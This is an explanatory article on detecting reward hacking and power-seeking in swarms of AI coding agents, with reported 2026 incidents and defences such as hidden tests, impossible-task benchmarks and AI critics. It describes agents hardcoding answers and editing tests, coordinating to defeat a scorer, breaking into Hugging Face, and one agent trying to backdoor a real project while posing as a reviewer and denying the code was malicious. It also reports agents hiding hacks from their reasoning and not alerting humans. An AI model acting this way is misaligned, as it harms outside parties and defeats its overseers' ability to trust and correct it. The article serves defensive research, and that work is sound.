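# Detecting reward hacking and power-seeking in swarms of software agents

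## Software swarms, reward hacking and power-seeking

A software swarm is a group of AI agents that work in parallel on software tasks. Each agent combines a large language model with software that lets the model run commands, edit files, call tools and read the output. A swarm can do larger jobs than a single agent, such as auditing a whole codebase, but it can also do damage on that scale, faster than a person can read what the agents write. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that departs from what the agents' operator wants. Two of its many forms are reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend, and power-seeking, in which an agent acquires access, resources, persistence or influence over other agents beyond what its task needs and permits.

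### Designed and accidental swarms

In a designed swarm, an orchestrator agent splits up a task and hands each part to a subagent over a channel that the operator has provided. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement to a hub with spokes. The orchestrator collects and combines the results, and the subagents generally cannot see the full task.

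Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a feature of this kind in Claude Code, the AI company's coding tool. The user describes a job, and the model, Claude, writes a short program that starts the subagents, gives each its instructions and gathers their results. A run can involve dozens to hundreds of agents, with at most 16 running at once by default and at most 1,000 in total. To find missing login checks in a web application, for example, a user can have one agent read each file and other agents try to refute the findings. The intermediate results stay inside the program, so the Claude session that launched the run receives only the final answer. The user can still open any agent in a progress view and read its prompt, recent tool calls and result.

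Such subagents report back to whatever started them. Claude Code also has "agent teams", whose members message each other directly. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes this feature as experimental and off by default. OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, also starts specialised agents in parallel and merges their answers, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. In March 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) listed seven coding tools with subagents.

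An accidental swarm forms when agents that their operator meant to keep apart discover each other, usually through shared infrastructure, and start to cooperate. They then communicate through an unsanctioned channel, meaning one that the operator did not provide or permit. The testing organisation METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on one such channel in July 2026, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An accidental swarm is much harder to monitor than a designed one because the operator has no plan, membership list or message log for it.

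### Reward hacking

Suppose an agent has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and four tests check the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. The agent submits a function that answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for everything else. All four tests pass, but the function is wrong about 2028. This is a reward hack because the agent gets full marks without producing the working function that the designers wanted. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) lists hardcoded answers and changes to the tests as typical cases, and adds its own case, in which tests passed only because the agent had made up a replacement for a missing component.

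Measuring the gap takes some care. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, run each submission through two evaluators. The lenient one is a standard testing framework, with which the submitted code can interfere. The strict one calls the function directly, in isolation, and compares its answers with the expected ones. They confirm a hack only if three conditions hold together:

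- the submission passes the lenient evaluator;
- it fails the strict one;
- its code contains one of three known ways of manipulating the framework.

The second condition is needed because suspicious code may never run, or may sit beside a correct solution that did not need it. The third is needed because an honest program can fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. The definition is precise but narrow. The leap-year function would not meet it, since it manipulates nothing and gives the right answer on every input the strict evaluator tests. Some of the models that Hu and colleagues trained passed the strict evaluator mainly by hardcoding answers.

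Agents can learn to hack rewards through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely to recur. Hu and colleagues rewarded four small models for passing the lenient evaluator, after the models had learned of its weaknesses from their instructions or from earlier training documents. In all four, the pass rate on the lenient evaluator rose above the rate on the strict one. Instructions that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. Similarly, in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, agents made up components less often when ordered not to, but did not stop entirely.

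Researchers disagree over whether the act or the outcome makes something a hack. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any forbidden edit to the tests as a hack, even when the final answer is correct. It does so because the edit is unambiguous, whereas a verdict on correctness varies with the checker, and because the rule given to the agents also prohibited it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly notes that when an agent looks up the original fix for a bug, passing the tests doesn't show that it produced the patch legitimately. A check of the final product may therefore clear a run that a check of the agent's conduct would flag. That may be acceptable to an operator who only needs a working patch, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether the agent will respect a limit next time.

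### Power-seeking

In detection, an agent seeks power if it uses credentials that nobody issued to it, takes computing capacity its task does not need, arranges for its processes to keep running after the task ends, or assumes authority over other agents by commanding them, locking them out or shutting them down. The definition refers to acts because nobody can observe ambition in software. Mathematical definitions of power also exist, but an operator can check a log directly for these acts.

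The comparison depends on a statement of what the task requires and allows. An agent that releases software needs some credentials, and an orchestrator has authority over its subagents by design. The same command may therefore be routine from one agent and a serious warning sign from another.

Reward hacking can lead to power-seeking. An agent gets stuck, perhaps because its task is impossible. It could still get the score by deceiving the scorer, but it would first have to learn how the scoring works, and it lacks permission to read the relevant files. Its next step is to seek access and, if it cannot get that alone, to recruit other agents. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that goals that require more resources push agents toward influencing other agents, and observes that OpenAI's agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting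 stuck. METR likewise traces the attack on Hugging Face to an effort to understand the scorer. Reward hacking does not always lead to power-seeking, since the agent that wrote the leap-year function needed no extra access.

The sequence also doesn't require a lasting hidden goal, such as a plan that an agent conceals from one task to the next. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates this. Anthropic started three copies of one model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. Over the next four hours, copies of every model tested came to treat the others' work as deliberate obstruction and sabotaged it. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by revoking the others' access. It took authority over other agents without permission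 because it followed an ordinary instruction too single-mindedly.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Each model was run 120 times. With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some of the truces came only after one agent had locked the rest out and then relented. Since Anthropic built the clash into the instructions, the figures describe conduct during a conflict and don't show how often conflicts arise. They still support Anderson's general warning about safety arguments, which is that evidence that a model has no coherent goal across different situations does not rule out dangerous behaviour brought on by one situation.

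### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. Reid and colleagues conclude that organisations cannot establish the safety of a group by analysing its members one at a time.

Splitting a harmful task into parts is the simplest way to make it hard to recognise. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to divide an espionage operation into subtasks that looked harmless and had other Claude agents carry them out. According to Anderson, Anthropic's monitoring missed the subtasks because they were harmful only in combination. The group split the operation deliberately, but an orchestrator splits every task it receives, so subagents in a designed swarm routinely lack the information they would need to recognise that the whole task is harmful.

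Behaviour can also spread from agent to agent. Hu and colleagues took passing solutions from agents that had learned to hack in training and gave them as references to agents without that training. With ten references from one source, confirmed hacks made up 84.9% of submissions from Claude Opus 4.7, 17.4% from Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% from GPT-5.5. With references from another source, which used a cruder-looking hack, the rate for Opus 4.7 was only 18.6%. How readily a hack spreads therefore depends on the receiving model and on whether the hack resembles normal engineering. Real incidents provide weaker evidence of spread. Anderson points out that the agents in the July attack would probably not have found the shared channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, in which case their peers may have helped them justify cheating more than they changed their behaviour.

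Copies of one model tend to do the same thing in similar circumstances, so their errors tend to be correlated. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. This similarity becomes harmful when reviewing agents share a blind spot. Suppose three reviewers each miss one flaw in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given flaw one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies that overlook exactly the same flaws, all three miss it one time in ten, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first one missed.

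Reid and colleagues call this problem monoculture and distinguish it from conformity, in which agents talk each other into an error. Cutting the channels between agents can stop conformity but does not reduce monoculture. How bad monoculture is outside the laboratory remains uncertain. Anthropic expects agents there to vary more than its test agents did, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model. Groups can also be safer than individuals. Reid and colleagues note that votes among agents can cancel out individual mistakes. This benefit shrinks as the mistakes become more alike.

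### Where the evidence lies

A monitor is a model, classifier or rule that scores an agent's behaviour and can raise an alarm. A swarm's monitors, and the people who run them, can check six places for signs of reward hacking or power-seeking.

- Results are the code, reports or other products that agents hand in. Where these are too long or too difficult for a person to judge, checking them calls for scalable oversight: methods by which people or weaker models judge work they could not reliably judge unaided.
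- Actions are the commands, file edits and tool calls in an agent's trajectory, the full record of its run.
- Reasoning is the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts.
- Messages pass between agents over official or unsanctioned channels. They may contain signs of collusion, which is hidden cooperation toward an outcome the operator has not approved.
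- Records of permissions and resources show which agent holds which credentials, what it keeps running and how much computing capacity it uses.
- Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it reads and writes text. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how they produce the model's behaviour. One of its tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as deception.

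A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can infer misbehaviour from what it can read, and it can differ sharply depending on what that is. In two of the four models that Hu and colleagues trained, the written reasoning hid or disguised nearly every confirmed hack, although the hack was visible in the code. Access also depends on who is monitoring. A customer of a coding tool can usually inspect results and tool calls, but only whoever runs the model can inspect its activations.

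### Measuring a detector

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 trajectories, 100 of which contain misaligned behaviour, and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a chosen threshold. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misaligned | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 169 | 9,831 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that set it off, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Researchers often combine the two into "recall at 1% false alarms", the share of bad cases caught when the threshold lets one good case in a hundred raise an alarm. Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most alarms can be false. In the table, only 70 of the 169 alarms are genuine, about 41%. If just 10 of the 10,000 trajectories were misaligned, the same monitor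 would catch 7 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in fifteen would be genuine.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one bad and one good case. The bad case scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

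A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. If every misaligned run scores above 95% of the benign runs and below the remaining 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is zero, because any threshold strict enough to hold false alarms to 1% lies above every misaligned run. A monitor of swarms has to operate at strict thresholds, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten alarms in a single workflow of 1,000 well-behaved agents.

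## What misaligned swarms did in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, two sets of cybersecurity tests ended with AI agents attacking real targets. In the larger incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the smaller one, an agent that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

Most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack comes from METR. Two METR investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 trajectories with the chain of thought intact. This was too much to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was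 reading about, so METR's counts of messages are more reliable than its counts of motives.

### From an impossible task to a shared board

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent receives a target program and a flaw in it, and must prove it has broken in by submitting a "flag", a piece of secret data held inside the target. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only that flaw. In some tasks the flaw cannot lead to the flag, which the benchmark's developers had not intended.

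About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the research model was trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards of its commercial products because the tests were meant to measure raw ability.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal package store. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents' activity. On 8 July, after hours of work, one agent concluded that the flaw it had been assigned could never give it the flag, and it left a request for ideas where other users of the store could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part.

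Within an hour, one agent suggested a way to compute the correct flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check each trajectory and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by a forbidden route. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag too early. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the computed flag. Most of the later activity, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around this nonexistent check. The agents still cheated despite expecting a check, but they shifted their effort from finding the flags to faking how they had found them.

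### Delegation and sacrifice

About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. Within a day of the board's start, this second agent had become the main coordinator, although OpenAI had not appointed one. It divided the work into three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of the agents' own runs, and interfering with the grading. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. METR drew 30 trajectories at random and found that 9 of the agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

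The agents also developed rules. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a group waited for an absent owner, announced a countdown, and then acted in the owner's place. In another, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

Some of the research required an agent to put its own task at risk. The scorer ran only after an agent submitted its work, and submitting ended the agent's run. An agent studying the scorer therefore had to arrange for information to reach the others after its run ended, and a mistake could make it fail its own task. In other experiments, an agent had to disable its own target program with no means of restoring it. The coordinator assigned recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent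 that still had a very large budget hesitated but gave in after others urged it on. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

Despite this effort, METR found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way past the scorer by 13 July. They reached some intermediate goals, such as learning part of the command that started the scorer. METR doubts that a single agent of similar ability could have done the same, even in a long run, but it cannot tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

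### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers disclose private data. After a second agent reproduced the method and shared it, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and new coordinators were assigning them to specialised "lanes". According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

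METR counted roughly 700 attackers, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some took part only briefly. Only a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched found the board, and most of those were already looking for a way to cheat, so an ordinary agent that came across an attack might be much less likely to join.

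The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The agents' stated reasons

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons for joining in the trajectories of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

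| Reason in the agent's trajectory | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

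The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or other runs' records as the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI says more simply that the agents went to Hugging Face to find or steal the solutions. METR's account fits the sequence of events better, because the agents could already compute the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But the two motives are hard to separate, since a record of another run could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

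Only 21 of the 100 agents cited helping peers as a reason for joining the attack, but much of the other activity on the board showed the same willingness to help. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed none that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

In the trajectories that METR sampled, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that decided it was allowed. A few acted on the objection. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. An agent that had found access to an email account asked on the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). In most cases,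 the objection did not change what the agent did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. They wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. Some raised their concerns with the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

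### Causes in the tests and in training

OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks drove agents to the board. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93/198 against 0.07/700).

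No model has solved 22% of ExploitGym's tasks, though those tasks are not necessarily impossible. The benchmark's developers estimate that a larger share, 30–40%, cannot be broken with the intended flaw. Models may therefore have solved some of that share by obtaining the right flag another way.

Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Some had reasoning budgets far larger than any OpenAI offers to customers. When a task is impossible, an agent that rarely gives up will run out of permitted methods and start trying ones that aren't permitted, and a larger budget gives it more time to do so. OpenAI cannot simply train this persistence away, because it is valuable on tasks that are hard but possible.

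Agents began leaving messages before the incident. On 8 May, during training, an agent could not open the files its spreadsheet task referred to. It tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file deliberately left a note in the store asking for it. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from these exchanges to get online, and on 26 June agents gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the messages, but the new message board appeared two days later. The research model had done part of its training while the old board was in use.

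OpenAI traces the conduct to three developments in training, one of which is that training rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no setting for the time. The agent explored the machine, gave itself full control of it, changed the time directly and received the reward. Such probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

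The second is training with subagents. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, where cooperation is beneficial. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this and began to cooperate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Typically, an agent wrote a note as a memory aid or a test, and another agent found it and inferred that it was not alone.

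Third, this unauthorised communication became more serious during the training run that OpenAI examined. The rate of more significant exchanges, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, but the overall rate stayed roughly level, so a developer that only counted unauthorised messages would have seen little change.

This explanation is plausible but not well tested. OpenAI put it together in hindsight from its own records, and METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model trained without the collaboration tool, so it cannot separate the effect of that tool from that of the rewards agents earned by using the old board. Anderson considers the difference important because developers can change subagent training if it is the main cause. It would be more worrying if agents learn to collude simply because collusion helps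 with many tasks.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

Some evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI came two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real targets on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

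These numbers are weak evidence of how the two models compare. Most of the 19 actions belong to a few connected chains of behaviour, which a single Mythos 5 agent largely carried out. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) also points out that AISI has not shown that it tested the models under matching conditions.

One agent, assigned to break into a simulated company network, spent 34 hours on its plan. It searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise, and chance matches of names led it to two software developers who had nothing to do with AISI. It decided to try to corrupt a program that one of them maintained, because an update might carry the malicious code to a machine inside the exercise. It offered the code together with a genuine bug fix and used a second account to pose as an independent user who had checked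 the work. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and tried again with a new version. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

Coordination played a smaller part than in OpenAI's incident. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with account details that later agents found and used. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent had deliberately exposed its own credentials so that its peers could use them. Like OpenAI's agents, it went from working privately to using a shared channel, but this incident involved only a handful of agents and no board, coordinators or mass attack. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models with subagents as OpenAI does, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

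The agents were also given different rules. OpenAI's agents knew which method they were allowed to use and set out to get around the restriction. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access but did not explicitly tell them what they must not do there. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists this omission among the factors that may have contributed to the incident. The agents could not reasonably infer that they were allowed to deceive strangers, but because their instructions were looser, the AISI case is weaker evidence that agents will break a rule they have been given.

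It is also less clear what the AISI agent believed was real. It concluded in its reasoning that the website it was using was probably genuine, but it kept treating the developers as part of the exercise. AISI later reran the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasons that its targets are simulated and justifies this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacks when, if asked directly, it says that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. An agent's written belief that nobody will get hurt is therefore a poor excuse for its conduct, and a monitor that accepts such a belief at face value will miss attacks.

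### Power as a goal or as a means

If power-seeking is defined by conduct, the agents in the Hugging Face attack sought power. They used credentials that nobody had issued to them, took administrator control of OpenAI's package store and directed the work of hundreds of other agents. It is less clear whether they sought power for its own sake, but most of the evidence suggests that they sought it to get a higher score.

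The agents tended to stop pursuing access that did not help with the scorer. The main coordinator was looking for a route through Hugging Face's network to the machines that hosted its target program. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to abandon the attack, although its trajectory ends soon afterwards and METR cannot be sure why. Another agent had prepared to interfere with the grading but removed its preparations shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high.

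The volunteers are even harder to explain as agents that wanted power for themselves, because an agent that valued its own influence would not end its run so that others could learn how a scorer works. The agents also put great effort into deceiving the automated scorer but, as far as METR and OpenAI could find, rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, who would be the main obstacle for an agent that meant to keep its power.

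A wish for a high score explains only part of what the agents did. Agents that thought they had been disqualified kept working to improve other agents' scores, so their aim had become at least partly collective, perhaps because they had been trained to collaborate. The agents also searched very broadly for means to their goals. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed a general interest in infrastructure or credentials, and many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them. An agent that does not know what will get it past a scorer might find almost any access useful, so even a narrow goal can lead it to collect power widely.

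The power that agents gain while pursuing a goal can also outlast that goal. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used it to regain administrator control, and used that control to reach further into OpenAI's systems. They could do this whether or not they shared the earlier agents' aims.

Anderson expects future swarms to have more ambitious goals than the July swarm. He argues that if agents in a swarm occasionally pick up new goals, the ambitious goals will spread furthest because they give an agent the most reason to recruit others. He admits that this is speculative and that the July swarm kept to a modest goal throughout. He also argues that every attempt to remove swarms will leave the most persistent ones in place, and notes that the agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI erased it. But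 the agents that rebuilt it came from a model that OpenAI had partly trained while the old board was running, so they may have learned to build one during that training. In that case, no swarm survived the erasure, and erasing a board will do little good as long as the model's training still rewards agents for building one.

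## Checking the work with hidden tests, AI critics and debate

An agent has little to gain from a hack that earns no credit, so the most direct defence is to check the work in a way that a hack cannot pass. An operator can do this without reading the agents' messages to each other. The checks range from simple extra tests that run automatically to elaborate debates between models, which exist mainly as theory and small experiments.

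### Hidden tests

Coding agents usually work with visible tests, which they can run as they write the code. The operator can keep a second set hidden from them and run it on the finished code. Code that solves the task should pass both sets. For example, a leap-year function that recognises only 2000 and 2024 passes its four visible tests but fails a hidden test for 2028.

*SpecBench* (2026) uses this idea to measure reward hacking. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to a complete operating system kernel. The visible tests exercise each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features the way a user would. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates, so an agent that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. The gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. This is worrying for swarms because operators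 use them to produce more code than anyone can read.

Some of the gap may come from honest mistakes, so Hu and colleagues also looked for known manipulations in the code. The monitor in *Countdown-Code* (2026) reads the solution alongside both sets of tests and flags the solution only if it copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that cannot work in general.

Hidden tests also have to be kept where agents can't find them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes agents that searched a project's history for the finished solution and, when they found nothing, searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) describes a system that keeps the tests off the agent's machine. It waits until the agent's sandbox (its sealed-off working environment) has stopped, then copies the files out and runs the hidden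 tests on the copy. In a swarm, the operator could do this whenever a subagent hands in its part. Repeating it on the assembled product would help catch failures like the hidden ones in SpecBench, which appear when features have to work together.

A carefully built benchmark can keep reward hacks from succeeding. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software jobs, reports an audit of 20 tasks. On 15 of them, at least one agent tried to cheat, but none of the attempts earned any reward. The attempted hacks used between 5% and 45% as much text as honest runs on the same task, so a successful hack would have earned the reward with much less work.

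*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks. Read-only access restored most of their performance on legitimate tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still hardcode the expected answers. A sensible compromise is to let agents develop against one set of tests and use another to decide whether to accept their work.

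### Impossible tasks

An agent that passes the tests on an ordinary task may or may not have cheated. ImpossibleBench removes this doubt by using tasks that no agent can pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from LiveCodeBench, an existing benchmark of self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, an existing benchmark of bugs in real projects with many files. In the "one-off" version of a task, they changed the expected answer in one test so that it contradicted the written specification. For example, the test might require the program to report that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one.

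Zhong and colleagues instructed agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that made no sense. An agent that passed had therefore ignored its instructions. They also ran the known correct fix and the unchanged code against each altered SWE-bench task, and discarded the task if either passed. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version, alongside 103 puzzles.

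GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off project tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some agents edited the tests or hardcoded the answers. Others wrote programs that satisfied two contradictory tests by returning different outputs for the same input on successive calls. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks, perhaps because cheating also requires some understanding of the code.

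GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles under loose instructions and on 1% under the strictest. On the project tasks, letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Newer models still cheat on such tasks. Ghosh ran three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 generation on the puzzles. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off puzzles, and the larger Opus 5.5 cheated on 5 of 90. On 60 of these puzzles, telling Sonnet that an AI reviewer would read the transcript cut its cheats from 22 to 8. Telling it not to write special cases for the tests cut them to 1.

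Ghosh also found that in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case before running any test, and that repeated test failures predicted cheating no better than chance. In the July incident, by contrast, agents turned to the shared board after hours of fruitless work. On a small task, an agent can see the contradiction as soon as it reads the tests, so an operator who watches only for repeated failures will miss many hacks.

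*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises obviously impossible tasks for a different reason. An agent may conclude that the task is broken and try to repair it, openly and in good faith. The benchmark therefore uses tasks that look achievable and plants a shortcut nearby, such as a project history that contains the reference fix. An agent that looks for the fix has cheated even if it doesn't find it. Across ten kinds of work, cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. A model's overall rate is a poor guide to how often it cheats on software tasks, however. GPT-6 Sol had an overall rate of 72% but cheated on none of the software engineering tasks, while Kimi K3 cheated on 53% of them.

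*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and reports that agents took them at rates from 20.8% to 76.1%, with five of seven agents above 50%. A reminder to keep the results valid lowered the average rate by only about 6 points, so an instruction that nearly eliminates cheating on puzzles may do little on other tasks. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the shortcuts they planted.

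An operator could mix a few impossible tasks into a swarm's ordinary work. If a subagent reports passing one of them, the operator knows it has cheated without having to interpret its code. These tasks need strong isolation, however, because ExploitGym's unsolved tasks led OpenAI's agents to look for each other.

### AI critics

Tests only cover behaviour that somebody thought to test. Scalable oversight aims to cover the rest. Its simplest form is critique, in which one model looks for flaws in another's work and shows them to a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model. Critique relies on a specific flaw usually being easier to confirm than to find. In a designed swarm, the orchestrator can send every change to a critic before merging it, much as a Claude Code workflow can have some agents try to refute the findings of others.

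ImpossibleBench is useful for testing critics because every pass in it is a known cheat. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the transcripts. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on the puzzles, but on the project tasks Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and the more capable Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

One of the misses shows how an agent's explanation can mislead a critic. The task was to stop a program from relying on outdated names for two settings, but the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and explained that it was preserving "backward compatibility", meaning that old configurations would still work. The critic, Opus 4, accepted the explanation, even though the change defeated the purpose of the task. METR had a similar problem when GPT-5.6 Sol read the July trajectories and took on the viewpoint of the agents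 in them. A critic that sees the code and the specification without the agent's commentary is exposed to fewer such explanations, but it also has less evidence of intent.

Ghosh reports much better results with a newer critic. Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats in the study, while a set of fixed rules caught 27. It also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, or about 2.5%. Ghosh traced those flags to things the agents had actually done, such as trying to download software. The critic did equally well when it read only the agent's final report.

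The final reports worked so well because the agents confessed. When asked what it had changed and what the user should know, every cheating agent named its special case. Without that question, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Asking for such a report is about as easy as a check can be, and an orchestrator could ask every subagent for one. But agents may not keep confessing, because these had already finished and lost nothing by admitting what they had done. A developer who trained agents on whether their reports passed review might teach them to leave the admission out.

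The perfect score is also a smaller advance than it looks, because Ghosh used the small puzzles, on which the older critics already caught nearly nine in ten cheats. Ghosh did not test the large projects, which are far more like a swarm's output and on which the older critics missed around half the cheats.

### Splitting the check into parts

When a product is too large for one critic, an operator can divide the question "is this right?" into smaller questions, have different agents answer them, and combine the answers. This is called task decomposition. For a payment system, one agent might check whether each function returns the right amount, another whether two modules store dates in the same format, and a third whether every page requires a login. Each answer is small enough for a person to spot-check.

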